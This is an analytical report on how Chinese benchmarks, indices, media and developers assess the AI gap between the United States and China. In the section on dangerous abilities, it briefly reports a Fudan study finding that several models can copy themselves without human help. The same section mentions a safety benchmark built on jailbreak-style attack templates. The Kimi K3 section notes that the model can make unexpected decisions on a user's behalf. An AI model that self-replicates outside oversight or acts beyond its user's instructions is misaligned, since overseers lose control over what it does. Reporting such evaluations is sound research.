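A difference of 0.95 points may also be too small to mean anything. When a model passes a share p of n tasks, the standard error, a measure of how far luck in the choice of tasks is likely to move the result, is:

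standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

SuperCLUE's tests may be quite small. The two coding scores from July, 75.79 and 68.42, are exactly what a model would get for passing 72 and 65 of 95 tasks. With 95 tasks and a pass rate of about 70%, the standard error on the coding score would be nearly 5 points. If all six tests were about that size, the standard error on a total score would be around 2 points, twice the reported difference between Doubao and GPT-5.4. Some of this error cancels out when both models answer the same questions, but probably not enough to rank them.

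Readers also cannot track progress by comparing the two rounds because, according to Kuai Keji, SuperCLUE replaced its ordinary code-writing test with one of coding by agents. Doubao's newer version, Seed 2.1 Pro, scored 65.95 in July, well below its predecessor's 71.53 in March, but it was not necessarily a worse model.

### The Hong Kong tests

A laboratory led by Jiang Zhenhui at the University of Hong Kong's business school has published more detailed results. Its rankings changed sharply within two months as it switched to different questions.

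On 25 August 2025 the laboratory announced a test of 36 American and Chinese models on reasoning problems written in Chinese. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro came first overall and GPT-5 second, according to HKU Business School's *港大經管學院發佈中文語境下AI「最強大腦」評測* (2025). American models led both halves of the test, OpenAI's o3 in basic logic and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in reasoning about situations, but Doubao won because it did well in both.

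In October the laboratory published harder tests of more than 30 models. One set of problems combined pictures with text, and HKU Business School's *Advanced Capabilities* explains that a model needed both to find the answer. The other set used problems like those in school olympiads. Markers scored the answers for correctness, logical coherence and originality of method. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) concluded that American models led overall in advanced reasoning, although Chinese ones had made a breakthrough with pictures.

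| Test | Best American result | Best Chinese result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in Chinese text, August 2025 | GPT-5 (automatic mode), second place | Doubao 1.5 Pro (thinking mode), first place |
| Reasoning with pictures and text, October 2025 | GPT-5 (thinking mode), 91 | Doubao 1.5 Pro (thinking mode), 85 |
| Olympiad problems, October 2025 | GPT-5 (thinking mode), 48 | Qwen 3 (thinking mode) and StepFun's Step R1-V-Mini, 28 |

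*Evaluation of Olympiad Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, gives the clearest support for CAICT's finding. The six best models on its olympiad test were all American, and Doubao, the winner in August, was not in the top ten. The best score was below 50, well short of the maximum, so the test had plenty of room to separate strong models from weaker ones.

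The choice of setting also affected the results. In thinking mode a model reasons at length before answering, while in automatic mode GPT-5 adjusts how long it reasons. Jiang and colleagues noted in their report on the August ranking that it compared Doubao in thinking mode with GPT-5 in automatic mode. HKU Business School's *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts* gives GPT-5 a score of 91 in thinking mode and 85 in automatic mode, the same score as Doubao's. GPT-5's whole lead over Doubao on that test therefore came from the setting, and the August result might have been different if the laboratory had used thinking mode for both models.

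The language of the questions also matters. Jiang said in August that a model's reasoning is closely tied to its cultural and linguistic setting, and that the laboratory was looking for the "strongest brain" in Chinese. That is a reasonable goal for serving Chinese users, but it doesn't settle which country has the best models, because an American model could lose points by misreading an idiom and still be better at the underlying logic.

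The 2026 round covered 28 models that can interpret images. *多模态大模型图像理解能力年度报告（2026）* (Jiang et al., 2026) found that basic image recognition was mature across the industry, but that models differed in advanced reasoning and aesthetic judgement. International models stood out in logical reasoning, while Chinese models improved evenly in all areas and did especially well on safety and compliance in Chinese settings. Chinese developers must train their models to follow Chinese content rules, so this last strength partly reflects local law rather than technical ability.

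### Tests of dangerous abilities

Some Chinese tests of American models assess risk. CAICT reports that a team at Fudan University tested 32 Chinese and foreign models for the ability to copy themselves without human help, and found it in 11. CAICT names Llama 3.1 70B, from the American company Meta, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B as examples. Both are open-weight models, and neither was the most capable of its time. If the team's results are right, models well behind the frontier can have a dangerous ability, and the size of the American lead is a poor guide to which country's models pose this risk.

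CAICT also runs a separate safety benchmark with more than 30 companies, universities and research institutes. It covers legal red lines, social ethics and data security, and contains over a million test items and more than 80 attack templates, such as prompts meant to trick a model into giving forbidden answers. CAICT describes the benchmark mainly as a service to help developers deploy models safely and does not use it to compare the two countries.

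### Gamed leaderboards and unrealistic tests

CAICT acknowledges weaknesses in benchmarks, including the kind it runs. Tests lag behind the models and still mostly resemble school exams, with little testing in changing, realistic conditions. Good questions are expensive because people have to check even those a model writes. Models used as judges have biases, and the alternative is to pay many experts. Developers also cheat on leaderboards, and popular tests such as MMLU and AIME, an American maths competition, are very different from the work companies want models to do.

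If test questions get into a model's training data, the model may recall the answers without being able to solve similar problems. This often happens by accident, since developers train on huge amounts of internet text, but a developer can also cheat by adding the questions on purpose. CAICT says methods for detecting it are immature. It also mentions developers who cheat by presenting someone else's model as their own, which testers can so far detect only through hidden marks in the model's output. In a comparison of two countries, a Chinese product that secretly ran on an American model would hide the gap between them.

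One solution is to keep the questions secret. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a private bank of 220,000 questions for *LLMEval-3* and drew unseen ones from it for each test. Most of the researchers are at Fudan, but several work for ByteDance, which makes the Doubao models. This secrecy makes it harder for other developers to cheat, but a rival might still object to a test that ByteDance helped design.

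Secret questions can greatly change the measured gap. On 28 October 2026, the ranking service Artificial Analysis moved 60% of the weight in its main index to private tests or hidden answers. It also gave more weight to practical tasks for agents. Yang (2026) reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46.

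Part of the explanation may be that Chinese developers had been training for the old public tests. But Artificial Analysis changed the kind of task at the same time, and American models may simply be better at long practical jobs. The figures aren't enough to separate the two causes.

CAICT has tried to address some of these problems in its coding test. In September 2026 it introduced Fangsheng-Code 2.0 at a trade fair in Beijing, with more than 5,000 test items taken from real software projects. It divided 287 selected cases into three levels of difficulty. The tasks include writing code, repairing faults, testing small units of a program and interpreting technical documents, according to ITBear's *方升-Code2.0发布* (2026). Cao Feng, who heads the responsible department at CAICT's AI institute, said the question was now whether a model could keep completing complex engineering tasks reliably,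 rather than whether it could produce code.

The new test has five groups of measures, including whether the code follows a company's own rules, whether others can maintain it, and how much time and computing it takes to produce. A model that writes correct but expensive or untidy code will therefore lose marks it would have kept on an older test. Lower prices could help Chinese models on this test, even where American models solve more of the problems.

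CAICT has also arranged to build the test data with several leading technology companies. This is probably the easiest way to get realistic tasks, but if those companies also make models, they may know more about the test than OpenAI or Anthropic does. ITBear's account of the launch gives no scores for the new benchmark and names no American models, so it does not show whether the reasoning gap of December 2025 has since narrowed.

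### What testing from outside can establish

A well-run test can show that one model did better than another on certain questions, on a certain date and at certain settings. This is useful because it doesn't depend on what either model's maker claims. It's often enough for a company choosing a model to buy, provided the questions resemble the company's work.

A ministry usually wants to know why the gap exists, which test scores can't show. Chinese models might trail in reasoning because their makers have fewer chips, worse training data or less effective methods. Each cause would require a different policy, but all three could produce the same result on Fangsheng. Outsiders can seldom tell which is responsible, because developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, as Fudan University's AI governance centre noted in its summary of Stanford's AI Index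 for 2026.

Testers also have less control over American models than over Chinese ones. They can repeat a test on an open-weight model years later, as CAISI, the US government body that tests Chinese models, can with most of the models it examines. The maker of a closed model may see the test questions, and can change or withdraw the model. Testers who get access through a reseller also can't be certain that the reseller is supplying the model it advertises.

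This matters most for estimating the time lag, which requires testing models from different dates on the same questions and at comparable settings. CAICT's trend charts could support this estimate if CAICT published the scores and kept part of the test unchanged. But when CAICT introduces harder questions, it can give them to an old DeepSeek model and may not be able to give them to an American model from the same year.

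Even a perfect test would cover only released models, so the gap between the laboratories themselves could be larger or smaller than the one CAICT measured.

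## Indices and rankings, Chinese and borrowed

Chinese institutes also rank countries by combining figures for papers, patents, computers, companies and money into a single score. Their indices put the United States well ahead of China. Several Chinese writers who argued in 2026 that the two countries were about level relied instead on Stanford University's finding that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%.

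### The Global AI Innovation Index

ISTIC, the science ministry's information institute, has compiled the Global AI Innovation Index with Peking University for seven years. The United States has ranked first every year, and China has ranked second for six years running. In the 2026 edition, the United States scored 78.44 for 2025 and China scored 60.49, according to *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (Liu, 2026), an article in the ministry's newspaper, *Science and Technology Daily*. China was about 18 points behind the United States and 20.5 points ahead of the third country.

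ISTIC scores 46 countries on 41 indicators, which it groups into 15 categories and then into five dimensions: basic support, resources and environment, research and development, industry and applications, and international cooperation. Such an index is normally a weighted average. Press reports of ISTIC's index do not give the weights, so their readers can't tell how much venture capital, for example, counts compared with research papers. The index measures a country's whole AI sector, so a Chinese company could release the strongest model in the world without changing China's total very much.

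The gap between the two countries was 22.02 points in 2023, 19.96 in 2024 and 17.95 in 2025. Gao (2025), who covered the previous edition for Shanghai's *Xinmin Evening News*, gave the 2024 scores as 77.97 for the United States and 58.01 for China. The American score therefore rose by 0.47 points the following year, and the Chinese score by 2.48. At this rate the two countries would be level in about 2034, though three figures are a weak basis for a forecast.

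According to Liu, the gap shrank by more than 10 points on several indicators, including data-centre provision, AI patents per person, influential machine-learning models and activity in open-source projects. If all 41 indicators had equal weight, a 10-point change on one would move the total by about 0.24 points, and the same change on all four would move it by about one point. Single indicators can also jump for reasons that may not last. Britain's score for AI venture capital rose by nearly 35 points in 2025, and a few large funding rounds might be enough to explain that.

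ISTIC was fairly frank about China's weaknesses. Li Xiuquan, who heads its research centre for key technologies, said China trailed in original basic research and high-performance computing. China still had fewer highly cited papers at the top AI conferences and less AI computing capacity, and its shortfall in venture capital had grown. A year earlier, Gao reported, ISTIC had said that China led the world in the number of papers at top conferences and in top journals but was weak in high-value patents.

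Huang Qi, ISTIC's Party secretary, stressed a more favourable comparison. ISTIC divided leading models' scores on an intelligence index by the compute used to train them, and found the Chinese models 30.4% more efficient on average than the American ones. This ratio tends to favour smaller training runs, because doubling a model's compute usually far less than doubles its score. If ISTIC used raw compute, a model that scored 10% lower after training on half the compute would look 80% more efficient, even if its developers had used the same methods. ISTIC probably also had to rely on estimates of the American companies' training compute.

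A large gap that shrinks by two points a year suits a ministry that needs both to show success and to secure funding, but this doesn't mean ISTIC arranged the result. ISTIC's account of China's weaknesses agrees with CAICT's finding of a shortfall in reasoning, and Liu reports that ISTIC also found American models ahead in coding, agents and mathematical reasoning.

The press reported the scores unevenly. People's Daily Online reprinted the *Science and Technology Daily* article, including the statement that the United States led by a wide margin. Xinhua's *Chinese report unveils new global AI development trends* (2026) gave foreign readers the number of countries and the main trends but neither country's score. Xinhua's Chinese-language report, which the armed forces' news site carried, also left out the scores. Xinhua may have omitted them for length, and anyone in China could find them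 elsewhere.

Fudan University's AI governance centre presented a rival index at the same Shanghai conference. It measures how well countries govern AI, and it also ranked the United States first and China second, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). The centre praised China for balanced growth and for sharing the benefits of AI.

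### Money and computing power

CAICT found a much larger American lead in investment, with about ten times as much money going into AI in the United States as in China in the first half of 2025. The American total had grown by 43.6% in a year, but CAICT gave no growth rate for China. It reported 738 disclosed investments by institutions in Chinese AI in those six months, 73% of them by private, foreign and individual investors.

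Stanford's figures for all of 2025 show an even wider gap, with private investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, or about 23 to 1, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Stanford and CAICT roughly agree about China, since CAICT's $3.67 billion for half a year and Stanford's $12.4 billion for the full year could both be right. They disagree about the United States, where Stanford's annual total is 7.5 times CAICT's half-year figure. CAICT probably counted American investment much more narrowly, unless that investment rose enormously in the second half of the year.

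Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Fudan centre, warned readers not to treat the 23-fold ratio as the gap in total AI investment. In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news and commentary site Guancha.cn, Cai explained that the ratio counts only private money, so it excludes Chinese government guidance funds (state-backed funds that invest in favoured industries), infrastructure and other public spending. Stanford had also noted that private investment data "likely understates" what China spends.

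*From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), by Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, had already drawn attention to the size of these funds. It cited a Stanford footnote estimating that guidance funds had deployed $912 billion between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion for AI. Spread evenly over those 24 years, the AI money comes to about $7.7 billion a year. Adding that to China's private investment in 2025 would cut the ratio from 23 to about 14. If the funds had spent all the AI money in the last ten years of the period, the ratio would be about 9.

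Cai's correction is sound, but a full comparison would also have to add missing American spending. Figures for private investment usually cover money put into AI companies, but not what firms such as Microsoft and Alphabet spend on their own data centres. Those firms planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars in 2026, so a complete count could easily widen the gap again.

CAICT's forecast for the power of the world's largest computing clusters implies enormous growth once it is compounded over three years:

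| Annual growth | Growth over three years |
|---|---|
| 2-fold (CAICT's figure for the trend since 2019) | 8-fold |
| 3.1-fold (low end of the 90% interval) | 30-fold |
| 4.2-fold (central forecast) | 74-fold |
| 5.3-fold (high end) | 149-fold |

The central forecast looks high. It implies that a cluster of a quarter of a gigawatt would grow to about 18.5 gigawatts, more than half of the 29.6 gigawatts that Stanford estimated for all the world's AI data centres. CAICT itself expects electricity to become a serious limit. But even much slower growth would favour the United States, which CAICT says has the biggest clusters now under construction.

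Chinese writers can make the gap in computing power look large or small by choosing what to count. Luo Zhiheng, chief economist of the brokerage Yuekai Securities, put the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at 75% and China's at 15%, according to an AI-generated digest of his commentary, Caixin's *The U.S.-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026). In *前沿大模型差距仅2.7%!中美AI竞争已并跑*, Shen and Dong (2026), of Renmin University's Chongyang Institute for Financial Studies, cited an Oxford University study's count of 26 major computing clusters in the United States and 22 in China.

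| Measure | United States | China | American figure ÷ Chinese figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major AI computing clusters (Oxford, cited by Shen and Dong) | 26 | 22 | 1.2 |
| Notable models released in 2025 (Stanford) | 50 | 30 | 1.7 |
| Share of world AI computing capacity (Luo) | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| AI investment, first half of 2025 (CAICT) | $38.1 billion | $3.67 billion | 10 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 (Stanford) | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |

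Shen and Dong used the number of clusters to argue that both countries led the world in computing. That is true, but a very large site counts the same as a modest one, so the number is a poor measure of which country has more compute. Luo's shares are a better measure, if they are accurate.

### Where the 2.7% comes from

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), appeared on 13 April 2026. Its 2.7% figure is the gap between two ratings on Arena, the voting site that CAICT calls LMArena. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503, and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the lower rating.

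Arena ratings work like ratings in chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one model's answer will beat the other's:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating)/400))

A 39-point difference gives the American model a modest lead. Leaving ties aside, voters would prefer it about 56% of the time, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) is about 0.56.

The percentage has no such meaning, because only the difference between the ratings enters the formula and the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's rating without changing its predictions, but the gap between these two would fall from 2.7% to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 points would raise it to 8.4%. Percentages of a rating can also make a very large lead look small. A model 400 points ahead of ByteDance's would win about 91% of votes, but its lead would be 27% by the same calculation.

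A 56% preference can also hide a large difference on hard questions. Suppose voters have no preference between the two models on four-fifths of the questions, because both answer them well, and choose the American model 80% of the time on the other fifth. The overall result is:

(0.8 × 50%) + (0.2 × 80%) = 56%

These shares are invented, but they fit the pattern in CAICT's tests. Arena's users choose their own questions, many of which are presumably easy for both models.

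The American lead on Arena was larger in March 2026, at 2.7%, than it had been 13 months earlier. In February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 had a rating of 1,400 and trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4%, according to the AI-generated digest of Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). That difference of about 6 points implies that voters preferred o1 about 51% of the time. The Next Web compared the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but those were differences in marks on fixed tests. Because the units differ, the comparison does not show that the gap was still shrinking.

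Stanford found a similar change in the gap between closed and open models. The best closed model led the best open one by 3.3%, up from 0.5% in August 2024. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this should matter to anyone in China tracking the gap with American models.

### How Chinese writers used it

Most Chinese accounts presented the 2.7% performance gap as near-equality. Cheng Yu, a reporter for the state-run newspaper *China Daily*, wrote that Stanford's findings marked a turning point and the end of a long-assumed American lead. In *Report affirms China's AI rise*, Cheng (2026) compared the gap with the 23-fold difference in investment and concluded that money no longer gave the United States a decisive technical advantage. Caixin, a Chinese financial news outlet, used "near-parity" in its headline.

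Shen and Dong, the Chongyang researchers, made a stronger claim in Chinese than in English. *China Daily* printed their English article on 18 August, and the institute then posted both versions online. The Chinese headline says that the gap is "only 2.7%!" and that the two countries' AI competition is now *bingpao* (并跑), or running side by side. The English text refers instead to a phase of parallel technological progress. In both versions, Shen and Dong describe the 2.7% as the gap in "comprehensive" performance, although it comes from votes on one website. They also concede that the United States still has an edge in developing the best models.

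By August the figure was five months old, and companies in both countries had released new models. Neither Cheng nor Shen and Dong mentioned the Arena ratings behind it or the growing lead of closed models over open ones. They may have relied on Stanford's summary, which also used the misleading percentage. The Next Web, a European technology site, repeated it too.

Xinhua's *China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026), a report on Stanford's index, opened with China's lead in papers, citations, patents and industrial robots, and listed the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models as one finding among several. China filed 69.7% of the world's AI patents, according to The Next Web, but Stanford found the United States ahead in high-impact ones. ISTIC had drawn a similar distinction in its 2025 index.

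The Fudan centre's reading was more careful but not entirely consistent. It wrote that the performance gap between the best models had "essentially closed", then explained that the two countries still differed in funding, talent and industry. In the same article it cited Stanford's warning against relying on single benchmark results and argued that existing tests could no longer measure real differences between the most advanced models. If that is right, two models could get similar scores without being equally good, and the 2.7% figure is weak evidence that the gap has closed.

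Cai, from the same centre, avoided this problem in August by using the investment figure rather than the performance figure. According to the interview's introduction, Chinese models still trailed the most advanced American ones, but Cai thought the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed the gap narrowing.

### "Around 3 percent" and seven months

In October 2026 *China Daily*'s *China narrowing AI gap with US* reported that the gap had narrowed to around 3%, "the lowest on record". It attributed the figure, which is a separate measurement from Stanford's 2.7%, to Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the American company Bloomberg. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts had put the gap at about 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May, and said it fell to 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

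The two series can't be combined. Stanford's figure for March was 2.7%, so a combined series would show the gap more than tripling by May and shrinking again by October, but the difference is in the method. *China Daily* reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure without naming the tests behind it, so readers cannot judge what 3% means. It might be a difference in ratings, as at Stanford, or in test scores. The harder index that Artificial Analysis introduced less than three weeks later showed how much the choice of tests can matter.

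The same article quotes Yu Xiaohui, a former president of CAICT, as saying that Chinese models are "broadly comparable" with foreign rivals in basic capabilities. His assessment matches the favourable half of CAICT's test results but does not mention reasoning capabilities.

The origin of Caixin's March 2026 figure, a seven-month American lead, is less certain. It appears in the machine-written digest of a commentary by Luo, an economist at a Chinese broker, and the digest gives no source for it. Luo probably borrowed the number from Epoch AI, which has estimated that Chinese models lag by an average of seven months. The figure therefore seems to be an American estimate and should not be cited as Caixin's own finding.

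Caixin's readers therefore saw a seven-month lead in March and near-parity in April. The two can be reconciled, because one is a time lag and the other a score gap. The top American rating on Arena rose from about 1,406 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or roughly 7.5 points a month. At that pace, ByteDance's model was about five months behind:

time lag ≈ 39 points ÷ 7.5 points a month ≈ 5 months

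This estimate is rough because Arena recalculates its ratings as new votes and models come in, and because the earlier rating comes from Caixin's digest. It is still fairly close to Luo's figure, and a five-month lag sounds much less like parity than a 2.7% gap.

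## What Chinese AI developers say about the gap

Several of China's best-known AI developers think the American lead is larger, or harder to overcome, than reports of near-equality suggest. They discussed the lead openly at a meeting in Beijing in January 2026. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have also admitted in the technical material published with their models that they trail the best American companies. Developers need chips, investors and customers, and each need can affect what they say.

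### The January 2026 meeting

On 10 January Tsinghua University and the developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, held a summit called AGI-Next. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match people at most mental work.) Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, convened it. The other speakers included Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI; Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), who led technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models; and Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had recently joined Tencent. DeepSeek did not attend.

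Panel moderator Li Guangmi asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin called this "a dangerous question". When Li pressed him for a number, he said 20% and called even that very optimistic, according to the translated transcript in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. In *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, CNN's John Liu quoted him as saying "below 20 percent". ChinaTalk cut the discussion to half its original length, so Lin may have said both.

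Some reports also made the pessimism sound more general than it was. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) attributed the estimate of less than 20% to researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading start-ups, but only Lin gave a number in the transcript. Tencent's Yao said the probability was "quite high".

Lin's 20% estimate was a forecast of who would lead, so it doesn't show how far behind Chinese companies are. A Chinese company could stay three months behind for five years and never take first place.

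Tang said in his speech that the gap "might still be widening", and that Chinese developers were releasing open models partly "to make ourselves feel good". His reason differs between the two accounts. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said that most American models were closed, while in eWeek's version, taken from the *South China Morning Post*, he said that the United States had many unreleased models.

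CAICT and others can test closed models, though a Chinese developer who looks only at rankings of open models will miss them. If Tang instead meant unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test, he was making an informed guess. Secrecy would also not by itself make the gap widen. A hidden American lead of constant size would leave the trend unchanged, so for the gap to widen, American companies would have to be holding back more than they used to.

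### Compute, money and risk

Lin was pessimistic mainly because of compute. He said American compute might exceed China's by a factor of 10 to 100. The economist Luo Zhiheng's figures for each country's share of world capacity imply only a fivefold difference. Lin was speaking off the cuff, and he may have been comparing leading laboratories rather than whole countries.

He was also concerned about how companies used their chips. OpenAI and others put a huge amount of compute into research on the next generation of models, he said, while meeting customers' needs already took up most of Alibaba's. The two disadvantages multiply:

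research compute ratio = total compute ratio × (American research share ÷ Chinese research share)

Suppose American companies have ten times as much compute as Chinese companies, the low end of Lin's range. If the Americans used half of theirs for research and the Chinese could spare only a tenth, the Americans would have 50 times as much compute for research. These research shares are invented, but they show how a company with many customers and few chips could fall behind faster than its total compute would suggest.

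Lin thought scarcity had some benefits, because companies with few chips have to design their algorithms and computing systems together, while rich companies can waste chips on models that turn out to be useless. He hoped Chinese engineers might one day design a model and its chip together, but said Alibaba had missed a chance to do so. In 2021 the company's chip team, which needed three years to produce a chip, asked him whether models would still use the same basic design when the chip was ready. He couldn't tell them. The design did last, and he regretted not having pushed the team harder.

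When the developers discussed money, they talked mostly about customers. Yao said that American businesses were more willing to pay for software, and that many Americans would pay extra for the best model. In his example, a very good model might complete eight or nine of a person's ten daily tasks and a weaker one five or six, but the user doesn't know in advance which tasks the weaker model will get wrong, so they have to check everything. By this argument, a modest gap in ability can produce a much larger gap in what businesses will pay, and therefore in what a developer can spend on its next model.

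Chinese developers also have fewer investors to turn to. Liu reported that pressure to show commercial results was pushing Zhipu and its rival MiniMax to list their shares before their American competitors did. Zhipu raised $560 million and MiniMax $620 million in Hong Kong that January. The combined total was about 3% of the $40 billion round that OpenAI had announced the previous March.

Yao considered research culture more important than chips or customers. Once someone has proved that a method works, he said, Chinese teams can usually reproduce it within months, and often improve on it. But he said they prefer safe problems, and few want to work on long-term memory or continual learning (models that keep learning after release) because nobody knows whether the work will succeed. He also thought Chinese companies cared too much about leaderboards, and praised DeepSeek for caring less.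 Lin agreed that Chinese teams are cautious. He said rich Americans had invested in early electric cars despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents, and that rich Chinese people would not have.

### Disagreement at the meeting

Yao still thought a Chinese company had a good chance of leading. He pointed to manufacturing and electric vehicles, where Chinese firms had started by copying and ended up ahead. But he said China would need to make progress with lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and develop a stronger business market. When Li asked which company was most likely to produce the next major change in method, Yao named OpenAI.

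He was also the only panellist who had worked at OpenAI, which gives some weight to his view that a leading American laboratory was not out of reach. But Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* noted that this was his first public appearance in his new job. A newly hired chief scientist would be reluctant to tell potential recruits that his company could not win.

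Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology compared AI with the internet, which began in the United States but led to world-leading Chinese products such as WeChat. He was more hopeful about consumer products than business ones. The comparison suits applications better than frontier models, because WeChat's success did not require China to lead in the underlying technology.

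Tang ended more hopefully than he began. He acknowledged a gap in research, especially in company laboratories, but saw a younger generation willing to take risks. He also said universities were catching up with companies. By his estimate, a company a few years earlier might have had ten thousand of the chips used to train models while a university had one or none, but the difference was now perhaps tenfold.

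Moonshot's Yang Zhilin, who was not on the panel, gave a talk on his company's engineering. According to ChinaTalk's summary, he said that Kimi K2 surpassed OpenAI on important benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The audience also heard that day that the gap might be growing. Both claims could be true, because a company can win on one benchmark and fall behind overall.

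### DeepSeek's estimates of its own lag

*DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek's technical report of December 2025, claimed performance comparable to GPT-5's on reasoning benchmarks but listed three ways in which the model trailed closed ones such as Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek's model knew less about the world because it had been trained with less compute, needed more tokens to produce answers of the same quality, and was worse at complex tasks.

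DeepSeek's assessment is nearly the reverse of CAICT's finding that Chinese models match foreign ones in basic abilities and trail in reasoning. Part of the difference may come from the models compared, since DeepSeek used GPT-5, which was already four months old, while CAICT also tested newer models. CAICT may also have used harder reasoning problems than the public benchmarks in DeepSeek's report. DeepSeek and CAICT agree more closely on long, complicated tasks, which DeepSeek counted separately from reasoning.

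The second weakness is easy to miss in a table of scores. If a Chinese model needs twice as many tokens to match another model's score, the table shows a tie, but the extra tokens use more compute, which is a disadvantage for companies with few chips.

When DeepSeek previewed its V4 model in April 2026, it said that V4's development trailed the best frontier models by about three to six months, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’*. The Next Web called this kind of statement unusual for a model release. The estimate is especially useful because few Chinese developers have given their own lag in months.

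The scores behind it vary widely. The table compares V4's strongest version, running at maximum effort, with American models, using DeepSeek's figures as given in Trilogy AI's *The Gap Closes Again*.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 | American model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 57.9 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 75.6 | −17.7 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 67.9 | GPT-5.4, 75.1 | −7.2 |
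| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 87.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 91.0 | −3.5 |
| HMMT, February 2026 (maths competition) | 95.2 | GPT-5.4, 97.7 | −2.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 93.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 91.7 | +1.8 |

V4 beat Gemini on programming problems but trailed it by nearly 18 points on factual questions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report, presents the factual score as a success because V4 beat every earlier open model on that test by 20 points. V4 was only slightly behind in the maths competition, but this is weak evidence that it had nearly caught up, because both models scored close to full marks.

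DeepSeek had promised in December to narrow the knowledge gap by using more compute in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Four months later, knowledge was still its weakest area in this comparison. Better engineering can't easily make up for a shortage of chips here, so the result supports Lin's view that compute is the main constraint.

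### Moonshot's admission about Kimi K3

Moonshot AI made a similar concession when it released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The company wrote in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model's overall performance still trailed "the most powerful proprietary models", and named Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It repeated this in its technical report, and in August Fudan's Cai Cuihong cited the admission in the Guancha.cn interview.

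The launch post has a table of 35 benchmarks. These are some of the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE (software engineering) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| SWE Marathon (software engineering) | 42 | 35 | 39 |
| Kimi Code Bench 2.0 (Moonshot's own coding test) | 72.9 | 76.9 | 64.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work, rated like chess players) | 1,668 | 1,760 | 1,748 |

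Fable 5 scored higher than K3 on 22 of the 35 tests, including Moonshot's own coding test. K3 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on at least 19. Moonshot could have used that count to claim second place in the world, but it ranked K3 third.

One reason may be in the post's list of limitations, where Moonshot admits "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the two American models. The company also warns that K3 can make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear. Benchmarks that check only whether a model finished a task would miss much of this. Yao made a similar point in January, when he said that Claude might not top the programming leaderboards but everyone knew it was among the most usable models.

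The scores call for some caution. Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort, and the technology news site The Decoder noted that the company tested the models with three different agent systems, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks. When Fable 5 refused a request under Anthropic's usage policy, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 could answer instead, which may have lowered some of Fable 5's scores. But Moonshot took many American results from the American companies' own posts and public leaderboards, so it had less room to understate their performance.

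Moonshot also offered a theory of why the gap might grow. GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that the company distinguishes compute used for bigger models and more data from compute used for reinforcement learning and for longer thinking at the time of use. Developers of open models had made quick progress with the second kind but had mostly kept their models at around a trillion parameters. Moonshot argued that if they kept refining models of that size, their results would converge and the best closed models would pull further ahead. It therefore built K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters.

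Moonshot spent its own money on a larger model, although CAICT had judged six months earlier that larger models were unlikely to bring a fundamental change soon. K3's results suggest that the investment was worthwhile, but size alone can't explain the improvement, because Moonshot also changed the model's design, data and training methods. It attributes a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over K2 to those changes.

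### Outside checks on the developers' claims

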